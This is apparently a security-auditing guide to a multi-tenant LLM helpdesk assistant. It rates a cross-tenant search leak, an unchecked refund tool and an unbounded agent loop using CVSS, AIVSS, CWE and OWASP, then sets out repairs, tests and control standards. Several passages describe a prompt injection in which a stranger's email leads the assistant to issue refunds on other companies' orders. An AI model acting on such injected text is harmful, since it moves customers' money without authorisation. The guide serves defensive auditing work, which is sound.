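Requiring an account lowers severity only if accounts are hard to get. Only staff at Acme and Birch can log in to the assistant, so an attacker has to be a clerk or steal a clerk's login. If the product offered a free trial, anyone could become a tenant and search everyone else's documents.

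A finding that can be exploited only through a successful prompt injection is more severe than it seems, because an attacker can keep trying. If each malicious email has an independent 1 in 20 chance of working, an attacker who sends 50 has a 92% chance of at least one success.

Reading often does less harm than writing, but it can be harder to undo. Birch can't take back a contract that an Acme clerk has read, whereas a payment company may be able to stop a refund that it hasn't sent yet. Reading can also lead to writing if the stored text contains passwords or keys.

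The auditor should multiply the loss per request by the number of requests someone could make before anyone noticed. If each request exposes five passages, a script that asks thousands of questions could copy most of the collection.

Defects can also make one another worse. The original search can return a Birch order number, the refund tool accepts that number, and the loop allows any number of refunds in one request. An auditor who rates each finding separately will underrate their combined severity.

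### How CVSS works

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) turns some of these facts into a number from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are medium, those from 7.0 are high and those from 9.0 are critical. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the system. In version 3.1, the scorer makes eight choices, and most of them have a numerical weight:

| Choice | Weights that matter here |
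|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Over a network 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes) |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Changed if the harm extends beyond what the faulty component's own security authority controls |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | None 0, low 0.22, high 0.56 |

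The first four choices give a value for how easy the attack is, and the last three give a value for its impact:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

S = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

If scope is unchanged, the score is

6.42 S + E

and if scope changes, it is

1.08 × [7.52(S − 0.029) − 3.25(S − 0.02)¹⁵ + E]

The result rounds up to the next tenth and can't exceed 10. If the flaw has no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, the score is 0.

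### One flaw, several scores

Spring published CVE-2026-22729, the unescaped filter value in Spring AI, with a score of 8.6. That score assumes an attacker needs no privileges, but the description in the same record refers to "authenticated users". The scorer also judged that scope changes, and rated confidentiality high and the other two impacts none. Recalculating the score shows how much depends on two of these choices:

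| Choices | E | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account needed, scope changed (as published) | 3.89 | 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51 | 8.6, high |
| Account needed, scope changed | 3.11 | 1.08 × (3.99 + 3.11) = 7.67 | 7.7, high |
| Account needed, scope unchanged | 2.84 | 3.60 + 2.84 = 6.43 | 6.5, medium |

Each choice can be defended. Spring AI's developers can't know whether an application requires a login for the search, and under the CVSS 3.1 user guide, people who score a library should assume a reasonable worst case, which could be a public chatbot. For scope, a scorer can treat the document database as a separate system that the faulty library exposes, or both as parts of one application that decides who may read what.

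Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124651 Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an Expression Language Statement* (2026), an entry in another vulnerability database, rates the same flaw medium. Its CVSS 4.0 score is based on the attacker needing an account and on low impact to both confidentiality and integrity. The same choices would give 5.4 in version 3.1 with scope unchanged. The two databases' ratings therefore differ on both who can attack and how much an attacker gains.

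A published score for a library therefore assumes a hypothetical application. An auditor should redo the choices behind the score, which are listed in its *vector*, for the application under review. If customers never supply a filter value or key, this flaw doesn't affect the application. If logged-in customers supply values and the application also uses the filter to delete documents, integrity impact becomes high and the score rises to 8.1, even with scope unchanged.

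The assistant's own search has the same vector as the last row of the table, so it scores 6.5. It would score the same with 2,000 tenants, because CVSS has no separate metric for how many customers a flaw exposes.

The refund tool also scores 6.5, with high impact on integrity instead of confidentiality. The score is the same whether a clerk misuses the tool directly or a stranger does so through an email. The clerk needs an account, while the stranger needs only a clerk to ask the assistant about the email, and CVSS gives both requirements a weight of 0.62 when scope is unchanged. If an auditor rates attack complexity as high because the injection may fail, the score for the stranger's attack drops to 5.3.

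### What AIVSS adds for agents

OWASP's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System* (AIVSS) raises a CVSS 4.0 score according to what the agent can do. OWASP gives the example of a database injection flaw, which does more harm in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Version 0.8 came out in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

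The assessor rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changeable identity, interaction with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The formula is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

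The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 (the default) for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session and uses them for privileged actions. The CVSS score is 8.7. Seven factors are fully present, unpredictability and interaction with other agents are partly present, and self-modification is absent, so the factor scores add up to 8.

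uplift = (10 − 8.7) × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01

AIVSS = (8.7 + 1.01) × 1 = 9.7

The finding moves from high to critical. If the assessor decided strong protections were in place, it would score 6.5, which is medium.

### Is the multiplication sound?

The three ratings for each factor are *ordinal*, meaning they have an order but no fixed distances between them. Partial memory is more than none and less than full, but nothing shows that it is exactly half as dangerous as full memory. Adding the ratings assumes that it is, and that one full factor is as dangerous as two partial ones.

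Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.3. Agent A has five factors in full and none of the others, while agent B has all ten in part. The table shows what happens if "partial" has a value other than 0.5:

| Value of "partial" | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.6, high | 6.7, medium |
| 0.5 | 7.6, high | 7.6, high |
| 0.7 | 7.6, high | 8.5, high |

All three values keep "partial" between "absent" and "full", but they change which agent looks worse.

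OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It warns that a one-point difference doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, advises against averaging scores, and tells assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. But those warnings only cover how to use the final score, and the formula still produces that score by adding and multiplying ordinal ratings. CVSS 3.1 also multiplies ordinal ratings, so a score of 8.6 doesn't mean twice the harm of 4.3.

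The formula also counts some facts twice. In the credentials example, the CVSS impact is high because the agent holds administrator credentials. The assessor then gives the maximum scores for tools, memory and identity, largely because of the same credentials.

OWASP's ten examples range from low to critical under CVSS. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high, which makes the scores less useful for deciding what to fix first. The scores are this high partly because OWASP chose serious scenarios and assumed no protection. The lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, is provisional, and OWASP plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

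An auditor can still use the ten factors as a checklist of what might make a flaw worse in an agent. OWASP is also drafting a method that would use decision trees to get from facts about a finding to an action, without multiplying ratings.

### Rating the loop by maximum loss

CVSS has no metric for financial loss. Suppose the assistant's loop runs up a $50,000 bill, but the service stays available and nobody improperly reads or changes anything. The confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts are all "none", so the score is 0. An auditor could rate the availability impact low or high because the bill might exhaust a spending limit and shut the service down, but the resulting score of 4.3 or 6.5 would reflect the shutdown rather than the bill.

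AIVSS doesn't solve this. If the assistant's factors add up to 5, a CVSS score of 0 becomes 10 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 4.9 after rounding. The loop would get that score whether it could cost $1 or $50,000, and so would a harmless bug.

A better measure of the loop's severity is the most money it can lose before a limit stops it. Whoever pays the bill should set the severity bands before the audit. Here, a possible loss of up to $500 a day is low, up to $10,000 a day is medium, and anything above that is high. The examples use the earlier illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens and assume the model accepts prompts of up to a million tokens.

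| Limits in force | Largest loss per request | Largest loss in a day | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable ceiling | No ceiling | High |
| Eight turns, no budget | About $24 of input | No ceiling in the application | High |
| Provider's hard limit of $5,000 a month | About $5,000 | About $5,000 | Medium |
| Budgets of $0.50 per run and $100 a day per tenant | $0.50 | $200 for Acme and Birch together | Low |

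A run with no set limit might still stop when the conversation outgrows the longest prompt the model accepts. A loop that adds less text per turn can cost more before it stops, because the program resends the conversation more times. The cost formula for a growing conversation gives about 500 turns and $750 at full price if each turn adds 2,000 tokens, and about 5,000 turns and $7,500 if each turn adds 200. Some services can drop old turns to make room, which removes this accidental limit.

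The severity rating for the provider's spend limit covers only the bill, so the auditor should report the shutdown of a shared project as a separate consequence.

### Matching the defects to CWE

A severity rating describes how much harm a flaw can do, and an entry in MITRE's CWE catalogue identifies the type of flaw. Citing the correct entry helps developers find guidance and similar cases.

| Entry | Name | Where it fits |
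|---|---|---|
| CWE-862 | Missing Authorization | The original search and refund tool, which have no check |
| CWE-863 | Incorrect Authorization | A check that compares the wrong values, such as the ticket's tenant instead of the order's |
| CWE-639 | Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key | A caller who reaches a Birch order by supplying its number |
| CWE-441 | Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ("Confused Deputy") | The refund tool's use of `PAYMENT_KEY` for everyone |
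| CWE-770 | Allocation of Resources Without Limits or Throttling | The missing step and spend limits |
| CWE-835 | Loop with Unreachable Exit Condition ("Infinite Loop") | A loop whose exit the program can never reach |

CWE-770 (allocation of resources without limits or throttling) fits the assistant better than CWE-835 (loop with unreachable exit condition) because the missing control is a limit on what a run can consume. CWE-835 isn't a good match because the assistant's loop has an exit, and most runs reach it.

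One defect can match several CWE entries. The refund tool lacks a check (CWE-862), accepts another company's order number (CWE-639) and uses authority that the clerk doesn't have (CWE-441). The auditor should first list the entry that points to the repair, which is CWE-862 for the missing comparison with the stored order and CWE-441 for the shared key.

A vulnerability database entry can also name the cause of a flaw without mentioning the control it breaks. Cybersecurity Help lists the Spring AI flaw under CWE-917, which covers expression language injection. Someone who searched that database only for missing authorisation wouldn't find the flaw, even though it can break tenant isolation.

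### Matching them to the OWASP lists

OWASP publishes separate lists of ten risks for LLM applications and for agents. OWASP (2026) issued the current list for LLM applications in August, and OWASP (2025) released the agentic list in December 2025. The assistant's defects fit these categories:

| Defect | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Search without a tenant filter | LLM09, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses; the result is LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure | Identity and Privilege Abuse, because the search tool uses the application's access to both companies' documents |
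| Refund without a check | LLM03, Excessive Agency | Identity and Privilege Abuse for the shared key; Tool Misuse and Exploitation for the unchecked call |
| Loop without a limit | LLM06, Unbounded Consumption | Tool Misuse and Exploitation is the closest |

The search matches OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, which describes information leaking between users who share a vector database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that this category moved from eighth to ninth place in 2026 with its scope unchanged. The loop matches its agentic category less closely. That match is based on the AIVSS document, whose tool misuse category includes an attacker who makes an agent call an expensive tool repeatedly.

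### Why a list's rank is not a severity rating

The 2026 list bases three-quarters of its ranking on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on records of past incidents. ReversingLabs explains that the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement. Invicti, citing the list, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them (86%).

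The two sources sometimes disagree widely. Prompt injection is first on the list, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer clear cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would also be low if the risk were smaller than practitioners believe.

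The ranking therefore reflects how much each category worries practitioners and how often it appears in public records, not the facts of a particular application. In the assistant, the search lets a clerk read another company's contracts by asking an ordinary question. For a product that promises to keep customers' data separate, that is probably more urgent than the large bill the loop could run up. Developers who followed the ranking would still repair the search (ninth) last, after the refund tool (third) and the loop (sixth).

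A risk's rank can also change while the code stays the same. Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth to sixth between the 2025 and 2026 lists, but that didn't increase how much an unlimited loop written in 2025 could cost.

### Ratings for the assistant's three defects

These ratings assume that only staff at Acme and Birch have accounts, that the stored documents include private contracts and customers' emails, and that the model provider enforces no hard spending limit.

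| Defect | CVSS 3.1 | Rating | Reason | Fact that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with a shared key and no check | 6.5 | Critical | A stranger's email can trigger refunds on both companies' orders, with no limit on how many | High if no text from outsiders can reach the model, so that only clerks can trigger refunds |
| Search without a tenant filter | 6.5 | High | Any clerk can read the other company's private documents, and nobody can undo the disclosure | Low if the collection holds only public documents; critical if anyone can open a trial account |
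| Loop without a step or spend limit | 0 | High | Nothing limits the bill | Medium if the provider enforces a hard limit of $5,000 a month |

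## How are findings repaired and kept from returning?

A repair can take days to write, review and deploy, and anyone can exploit the defect in the meantime. Developers should therefore contain each defect first, then fix its cause, then make the mistake harder to repeat.

| Defect | Contain | Fix the cause | Prevent a recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked refund | Remove the tool and revoke `PAYMENT_KEY` | Check each call and use the caller's token | Run every tool through `run_tool` |
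| Unfiltered search | Switch off search, or limit it to public pages | Add the tenant filter and label old documents | Search only through `TenantStore` |
| Unlimited loop | Set a hard limit at the model provider | Add step limits and budgets | Call models only through `paid_call` |

### Containment

Deleting `issue_refund` from `TOOLS` only hides it from the model. The developer also has to delete it from `FUNCTIONS`, which determines what can run, and restart any worker that still has the old code in memory.

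The payment key still works after that, so the developer should revoke it too. Issuing a new key doesn't always disable the old one. According to Cisco's *Rotate and Revoke Secrets for the Agent Principal*, an agent's old secret stays valid for 30 days after a rotation unless an administrator shortens that period.

An answer cache or conversation memory can keep returning data that the search has already leaked, so both have to be switched off along with the search. *付録 D*, an inventory of controls from a draft OWASP standard, likewise extends an emergency shutdown to tools, credentials and memory stores. Before deleting anything, someone should copy the logs, cache and memories to a restricted place, because they may be the only evidence of past exposure.

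### One way through

Searches now go through `TenantStore` and model calls through `paid_call`. Tools need an equivalent, or the next developer to add one can forget its check:

```python
def run_tool(caller, ticket, call):
    rule, function = GUARDED_TOOLS[call.name]    # a tool can't exist without a rule
    args = json.loads(call.arguments)
    if rule(caller, ticket, args) is not True:
        raise PermissionError(call.name)
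    return function(caller, ticket, **args)
```

This version assumes that every tool function accepts the caller and the ticket. The code compares the rule's result with `True`, so it refuses the call if the rule returns no value. A developer can still write a rule that always returns `True`, but a reviewer can see that line.

### Documents without an owner

Once the filter is on, a document with no owner label matches no tenant, so nobody can read it. This is safe, but clerks will complain that documents have disappeared. A quick fix is to let the search accept unlabelled documents too, but that exposes all of them to every tenant.

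The developer should instead work out each owner from records. Everything uploaded before Birch signed up belongs to Acme. For later documents, the upload log may name the tenant:

```sql
UPDATE documents d SET tenant_id = u.tenant_id
FROM uploads u
WHERE u.document_id = d.id AND d.tenant_id IS NULL;

-- After moving the remaining unlabelled documents to quarantine:
ALTER TABLE documents
    ALTER COLUMN tenant_id SET NOT NULL,
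    ADD CHECK (tenant_id <> '');
```

The log has to record the tenant at the time of upload. The uploader's current employer isn't a safe substitute, because a bookkeeper may serve both companies or have moved from one to the other. A model shouldn't guess the owner from the text either, since a Birch contract may mention Acme. The last line of the SQL rejects empty labels, which `NOT NULL` allows.

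### Caches and memories filled before the repair

The simplest repair for an old answer cache is to empty it, though the application then has to generate some answers again. Adding the tenant to the cache key makes the old entries unreachable, but they become reachable again if someone restores the previous version of the code.

Memories are harder to clean. Suppose an Acme clerk asked about notice periods last month, and the unfiltered search put Birch's 30-day notice period into the conversation. The application then saved that fact as an Acme memory. The memory is correctly labelled as Acme's because it came from an Acme conversation, so the search will keep returning Birch's contract term to Acme even with the new filter.

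If the logs show which passages each conversation retrieved, the developer can delete only the memories from conversations that included another tenant's text. Otherwise it is safer to delete every memory saved since Birch joined. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed, so that later searches can't retrieve it. FINOS's *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, guidance from a financial industry open-source foundation, warns that embeddings and prompt logs can leak the same data. Restoring a backup can also bring back unlabelled documents and old memories, so backups need checking too.

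### Keys that several services share

Revoking `PAYMENT_KEY` may also break the returns page on Acme's website and a monthly accounting job. WSO2, which makes identity software, warns that services using an agent's old secret will fail after an administrator regenerates it.

If there is no sign that anyone has stolen the key, the developer can create a separate key for each service, move the services across one at a time, and revoke the old key when its usage falls to zero. The wait has to be long enough for the monthly job to run. An overlap like Cisco's 30 days is useful here but dangerous if an attacker may have the key. In that case, the owner should revoke it at once and accept the outage. As a compromise, some payment companies let the owner remove the old key's permission to issue refunds but leave it able to read orders.

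### Long runs that are legitimate

A limit of eight turns is enough for clerks' questions but would cut off a monthly report that needs 40. The report should have its own entry point, with a separate limit set by server code. If callers could select the higher limit in a request, a runaway or malicious request could use it too.

Waxell's *Recursion Bound Policy*, documentation for a commercial monitoring product, includes sample settings that limit a long-running research agent to 100 tool calls and set the response to `warn`. That setting appears to record the hundredth call without stopping the run. Even an agent that needs a higher limit must have one that stops the run.

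### Logging before refusing

A new check may refuse legitimate work that its author didn't know about. Running it in logging mode first shows what it would refuse, but doesn't stop attacks. Logging mode suits a check whose failure would do little harm, such as a new rule for $10 store credits. The refund tool should stay off until its check can refuse calls. The tenant filter should apply from the first day, because a few missing search results do less damage than showing one tenant another's contract.

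Developers easily forget to leave logging mode, since nothing breaks if they stay in it. Oracle makes the same point about spending: "A budget without intervention is only monitoring." An expiry date in the code helps:

```python
LOG_ONLY_UNTIL = {"issue_store_credit": date(2026, 12, 19)}

def refuse(caller, call):          # replaces the raise line in run_tool
    log.warning("refused by rule: %s, %s", call.name, caller.id)
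    if date.today() >= LOG_ONLY_UNTIL.get(call.name, date.min):
        raise PermissionError(call.name)
```

After 19 December the check refuses forbidden calls automatically. A tool that isn't in the list has no logging period. Somebody has to read the log entries before that date. If most of them are second credits on the same order, the rule may be too strict. If the log is empty, the auditor should send one forbidden call to confirm that the check runs.

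### Finding out whether data was already exposed

Version control and customer records give the longest possible period of exposure. For the search, that period began when Birch's first document entered the shared collection and ended when the filter went live. Investigators need the logs to find out what happened in between.

The most useful log records the caller, the caller's tenant and the identifier of every passage that each search returned. With that, one query finds the suspicious results:

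```sql
SELECT r.searched_at, r.caller_id, r.document_id, d.tenant_id AS owner
FROM retrieval_log r
LEFT JOIN documents d ON d.id = r.document_id
WHERE d.tenant_id IS DISTINCT FROM r.caller_tenant;
```

A plain `JOIN` with `<>` would omit deleted documents and those with no owner. This version lists them so a person can look them up.

If a passage from another tenant reached the prompt, the auditor should count it as exposed even when the saved answer doesn't contain it, because the model may have paraphrased it or used it later in the conversation. A passage that the application discarded before building the prompt is a less serious problem, provided the log shows where it was discarded.

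If the logs contain the questions but not the results, the auditor can restore a backup from the same period and rerun the questions with the old code. The new results only approximate the originals, because documents and embedding models change, but they can show whether ordinary questions returned another tenant's data.

Logs can also omit the tenant, and then they can't be used to establish who saw what. Aitherium's *The Silent Data Leak in Multi-Tenant AI*, a company's account of gaps in its own product, reports that none of the product's exported traces had a tenant label. The product also stored reasoning traces by session identifier alone, so two tenants with the same identifier could have read each other's traces.

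If the logs are missing, the company should conclude that exposure was possible and that its extent is unknown. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a clerk who is given another company's notice period may not realise it. The company should assume that callers could have read everything the search could reach, replace any passwords or keys in those documents, and tell Birch the dates and the kinds of document involved. Lawyers can then decide what the law requires.

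The payment company and the model provider keep their own records, so the auditor can compare the payment company's list of refunds with the support tickets, and the model provider's usage records with the application's.

AWS advises logging memory access events and raising an alarm when an agent tries to retrieve from another namespace. Logging identifiers rather than text keeps the log from becoming another copy of every tenant's documents.

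### Tests that run on every change

**Two tenants on every search path.** The marker test that confirmed the original finding can run for each path in a list:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("path", SEARCH_PATHS)   # vector, keyword, id, cache, memory
def test_other_tenant_finds_nothing(path):
    marker = path.plant(tenant="birch-test")
    assert marker in path.read(birch_clerk, marker)
    assert marker not in path.read(acme_clerk, marker)
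```

The test misses any path that nobody added to the list. It also sends only the tenant it logged in as, so a path that takes the tenant from the request body passes unless another test sends a false tenant.

**A refused call for every tool.** Each tool needs at least one example of a call that it must refuse:

```python
def test_every_tool_refuses():
    assert set(FORBIDDEN) == set(GUARDED_TOOLS)      # fails for an untested tool
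    for caller, ticket, call in FORBIDDEN.values():
        with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
            run_tool(caller, ticket, call)
```

Each test case should break only one rule. If an Acme clerk tries to refund a Birch order from an Acme ticket, the ticket check rejects the call even if the tenant check is broken. A test of the tenant check therefore needs a ticket that names the Birch order. A tool that rejects every call would pass this test, so each tool also needs a test call that should succeed. Neither kind of test covers argument values that its author didn't think of.

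**A model that never stops.** This stand-in always returns a search call:

```python
class NeverStops:
    def __init__(self):
        self.turns, self.responses = 0, self
    def create(self, **request):                     # ignores tool_choice
        self.turns += 1
        return reply_with(search_call("returns"))

@pytest.mark.timeout(30)
def test_loop_stops(monkeypatch):
    fake = NeverStops()
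    monkeypatch.setattr(assistant, "llm", fake)
    ask_as(acme_clerk, "What is the returns policy?")
    assert fake.turns == MAX_TURNS
```

The timeout stops a broken loop from hanging the build. Further versions of the test should give the loop empty text and invalid JSON, because the code may handle those replies in a branch that skips the counter. The test can't detect a sub-agent with its own model client or a job queue that restarts the whole run.

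**Parallel runs against one budget.** Twenty runs each try to reserve $4 from a tenant that has $5 left:

```python
def test_parallel_reservations():       # run and user ceilings are higher
    def attempt(n):
        try:
            budgets.reserve(4, run=f"run-{n}", user="test", tenant="acme-test")
            return 1
        except BudgetExceeded:
            return 0
    with ThreadPoolExecutor(20) as pool:
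        assert sum(pool.map(attempt, range(20))) == 1
```

This test needs the real database and should also run from two processes at once. Microsoft describes a cost control for agents that by default reads a local copy of the count and updates the shared one just after each call. This saves a network round trip, but the copies can briefly differ, and a test within one process wouldn't reveal the difference. Even a good test can miss a race that depends on rare timing, and it doesn't check whether the estimated cost is high enough.

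**A ban on the unguarded clients.** Ruff, a program that checks Python code against rules, can fail the build when any other module imports them:

```toml
[tool.ruff.lint]
extend-select = ["TID251"]

[tool.ruff.lint.flake8-tidy-imports.banned-api]
"helpdesk.store".msg = "Use TenantStore"
"helpdesk.payments".msg = "Use run_tool"
"openai".msg = "Use paid_call"

[tool.ruff.lint.per-file-ignores]
"src/guarded/*" = ["TID251"]
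```

The ban doesn't catch code that contacts the model provider over plain HTTP, scripts in other repositories, or mistakes inside `src/guarded`. A developer can also suppress it with a comment. Most of these gaps close if the guarded code runs as a separate service and only that service has the database password and provider key.

Settings outside the repository, such as a provider's hard limit, need regularly scheduled manual tests. *Verification & Testing*, guidance for administrators of Microsoft's Power Platform, lists seven manual tests of agents' orchestration limits to repeat every quarter and whenever someone changes how the agents call one another.

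### A closing checklist

OWASP's *AI Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, where level 1 is for every AI application and level 3 is for systems such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends aiming for at least level 2 in most production systems, which fits an assistant that holds contracts and customers' emails.

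Chapter 8 covers memory, embeddings and vector databases. For the search defect, an auditor can use it with a FINOS control that calls for document-level access rules on every query path, including similarity, hybrid and filtered queries. Under that control, the repaired `search_documents` passes only if the keyword search, the cache and the other paths also apply those rules.

Chapter 9 covers agents. According to Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, it includes execution budgets, loop control, human approval for high-impact actions, authorisation at run time and a way to shut agents down. An earlier draft of the chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, sets out such requirements in detail. Applied to the repaired assistant, some of them give these results:

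| Requirement in the draft | Level | Repaired assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits on depth, parallel work, time, tokens and money | 1 | Fail: nothing limits a run's total time |
| Restrict both the tools and the argument values an agent may use | 1 | Pass, through `run_tool` |
| Add up spending across a chain of requests and stop at the limit | 2 | Pass, if restarted jobs keep their `run_id` |
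| Make approvals expire and work only once | 2 | Open until the auditor reads the `approvals` code |
| Make access decisions in ordinary code, "never by the AI model itself" | 2 | Pass |
| Check the agent's own permissions and the user's separately | 2 | Open until the auditor reads the authorisation server's policy |

The draft also states that a single token cap at a gateway doesn't meet its budget requirement, because the software that runs the agent must enforce the limits itself.

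Requirement numbers changed between the draft and version 1.0. Requirement 9.4.3 concerns tamper-evident logs in the draft, but in version 1.0 it requires agents' credentials to rotate on a schedule. OWASP therefore recommends including the version when citing a requirement, as in `v1.0-C9.4.3`.

### Enforcing one policy across several agents

`run_tool` protects one Python program. A company with agents in four frameworks would have to write the same refund rule four times and keep the copies consistent. The *Agent Control Standard* (ACS) defines a common interface for such rules. According to Forkast, the security company Zenity developed ACS, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation.

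*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a standard in which the software hosting an agent calls a *hook* before an action runs. The hook is a function that passes the tool, arguments, identity and earlier turns to a separate program called a Guardian Agent, which can permit, deny, modify, ask about or defer the action. There are hooks for tool calls, document retrieval, memory reads and writes, and the start of a sub-agent. The standard also specifies a common log format and a live inventory of each agent's models, tools and memory stores.

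Auditors can verify the requirements in AISVS, and developers can use ACS to enforce some of them while the agent runs. Someone still has to write the rule that a clerk may refund only the order on the open ticket, and the host has to call the hook on every path. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, sells controls of this kind, and the article reports no measurements of how well they work. ACS was at version 0.1.0 in May.

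An auditor should also test what happens when the policy breaks. Microsoft publishes an exercise for this with its Agent Control Specification, a separate project with the same initials. The developer points the tool-name setting at a field that doesn't exist and runs the agent again. The host should then refuse the tool call.
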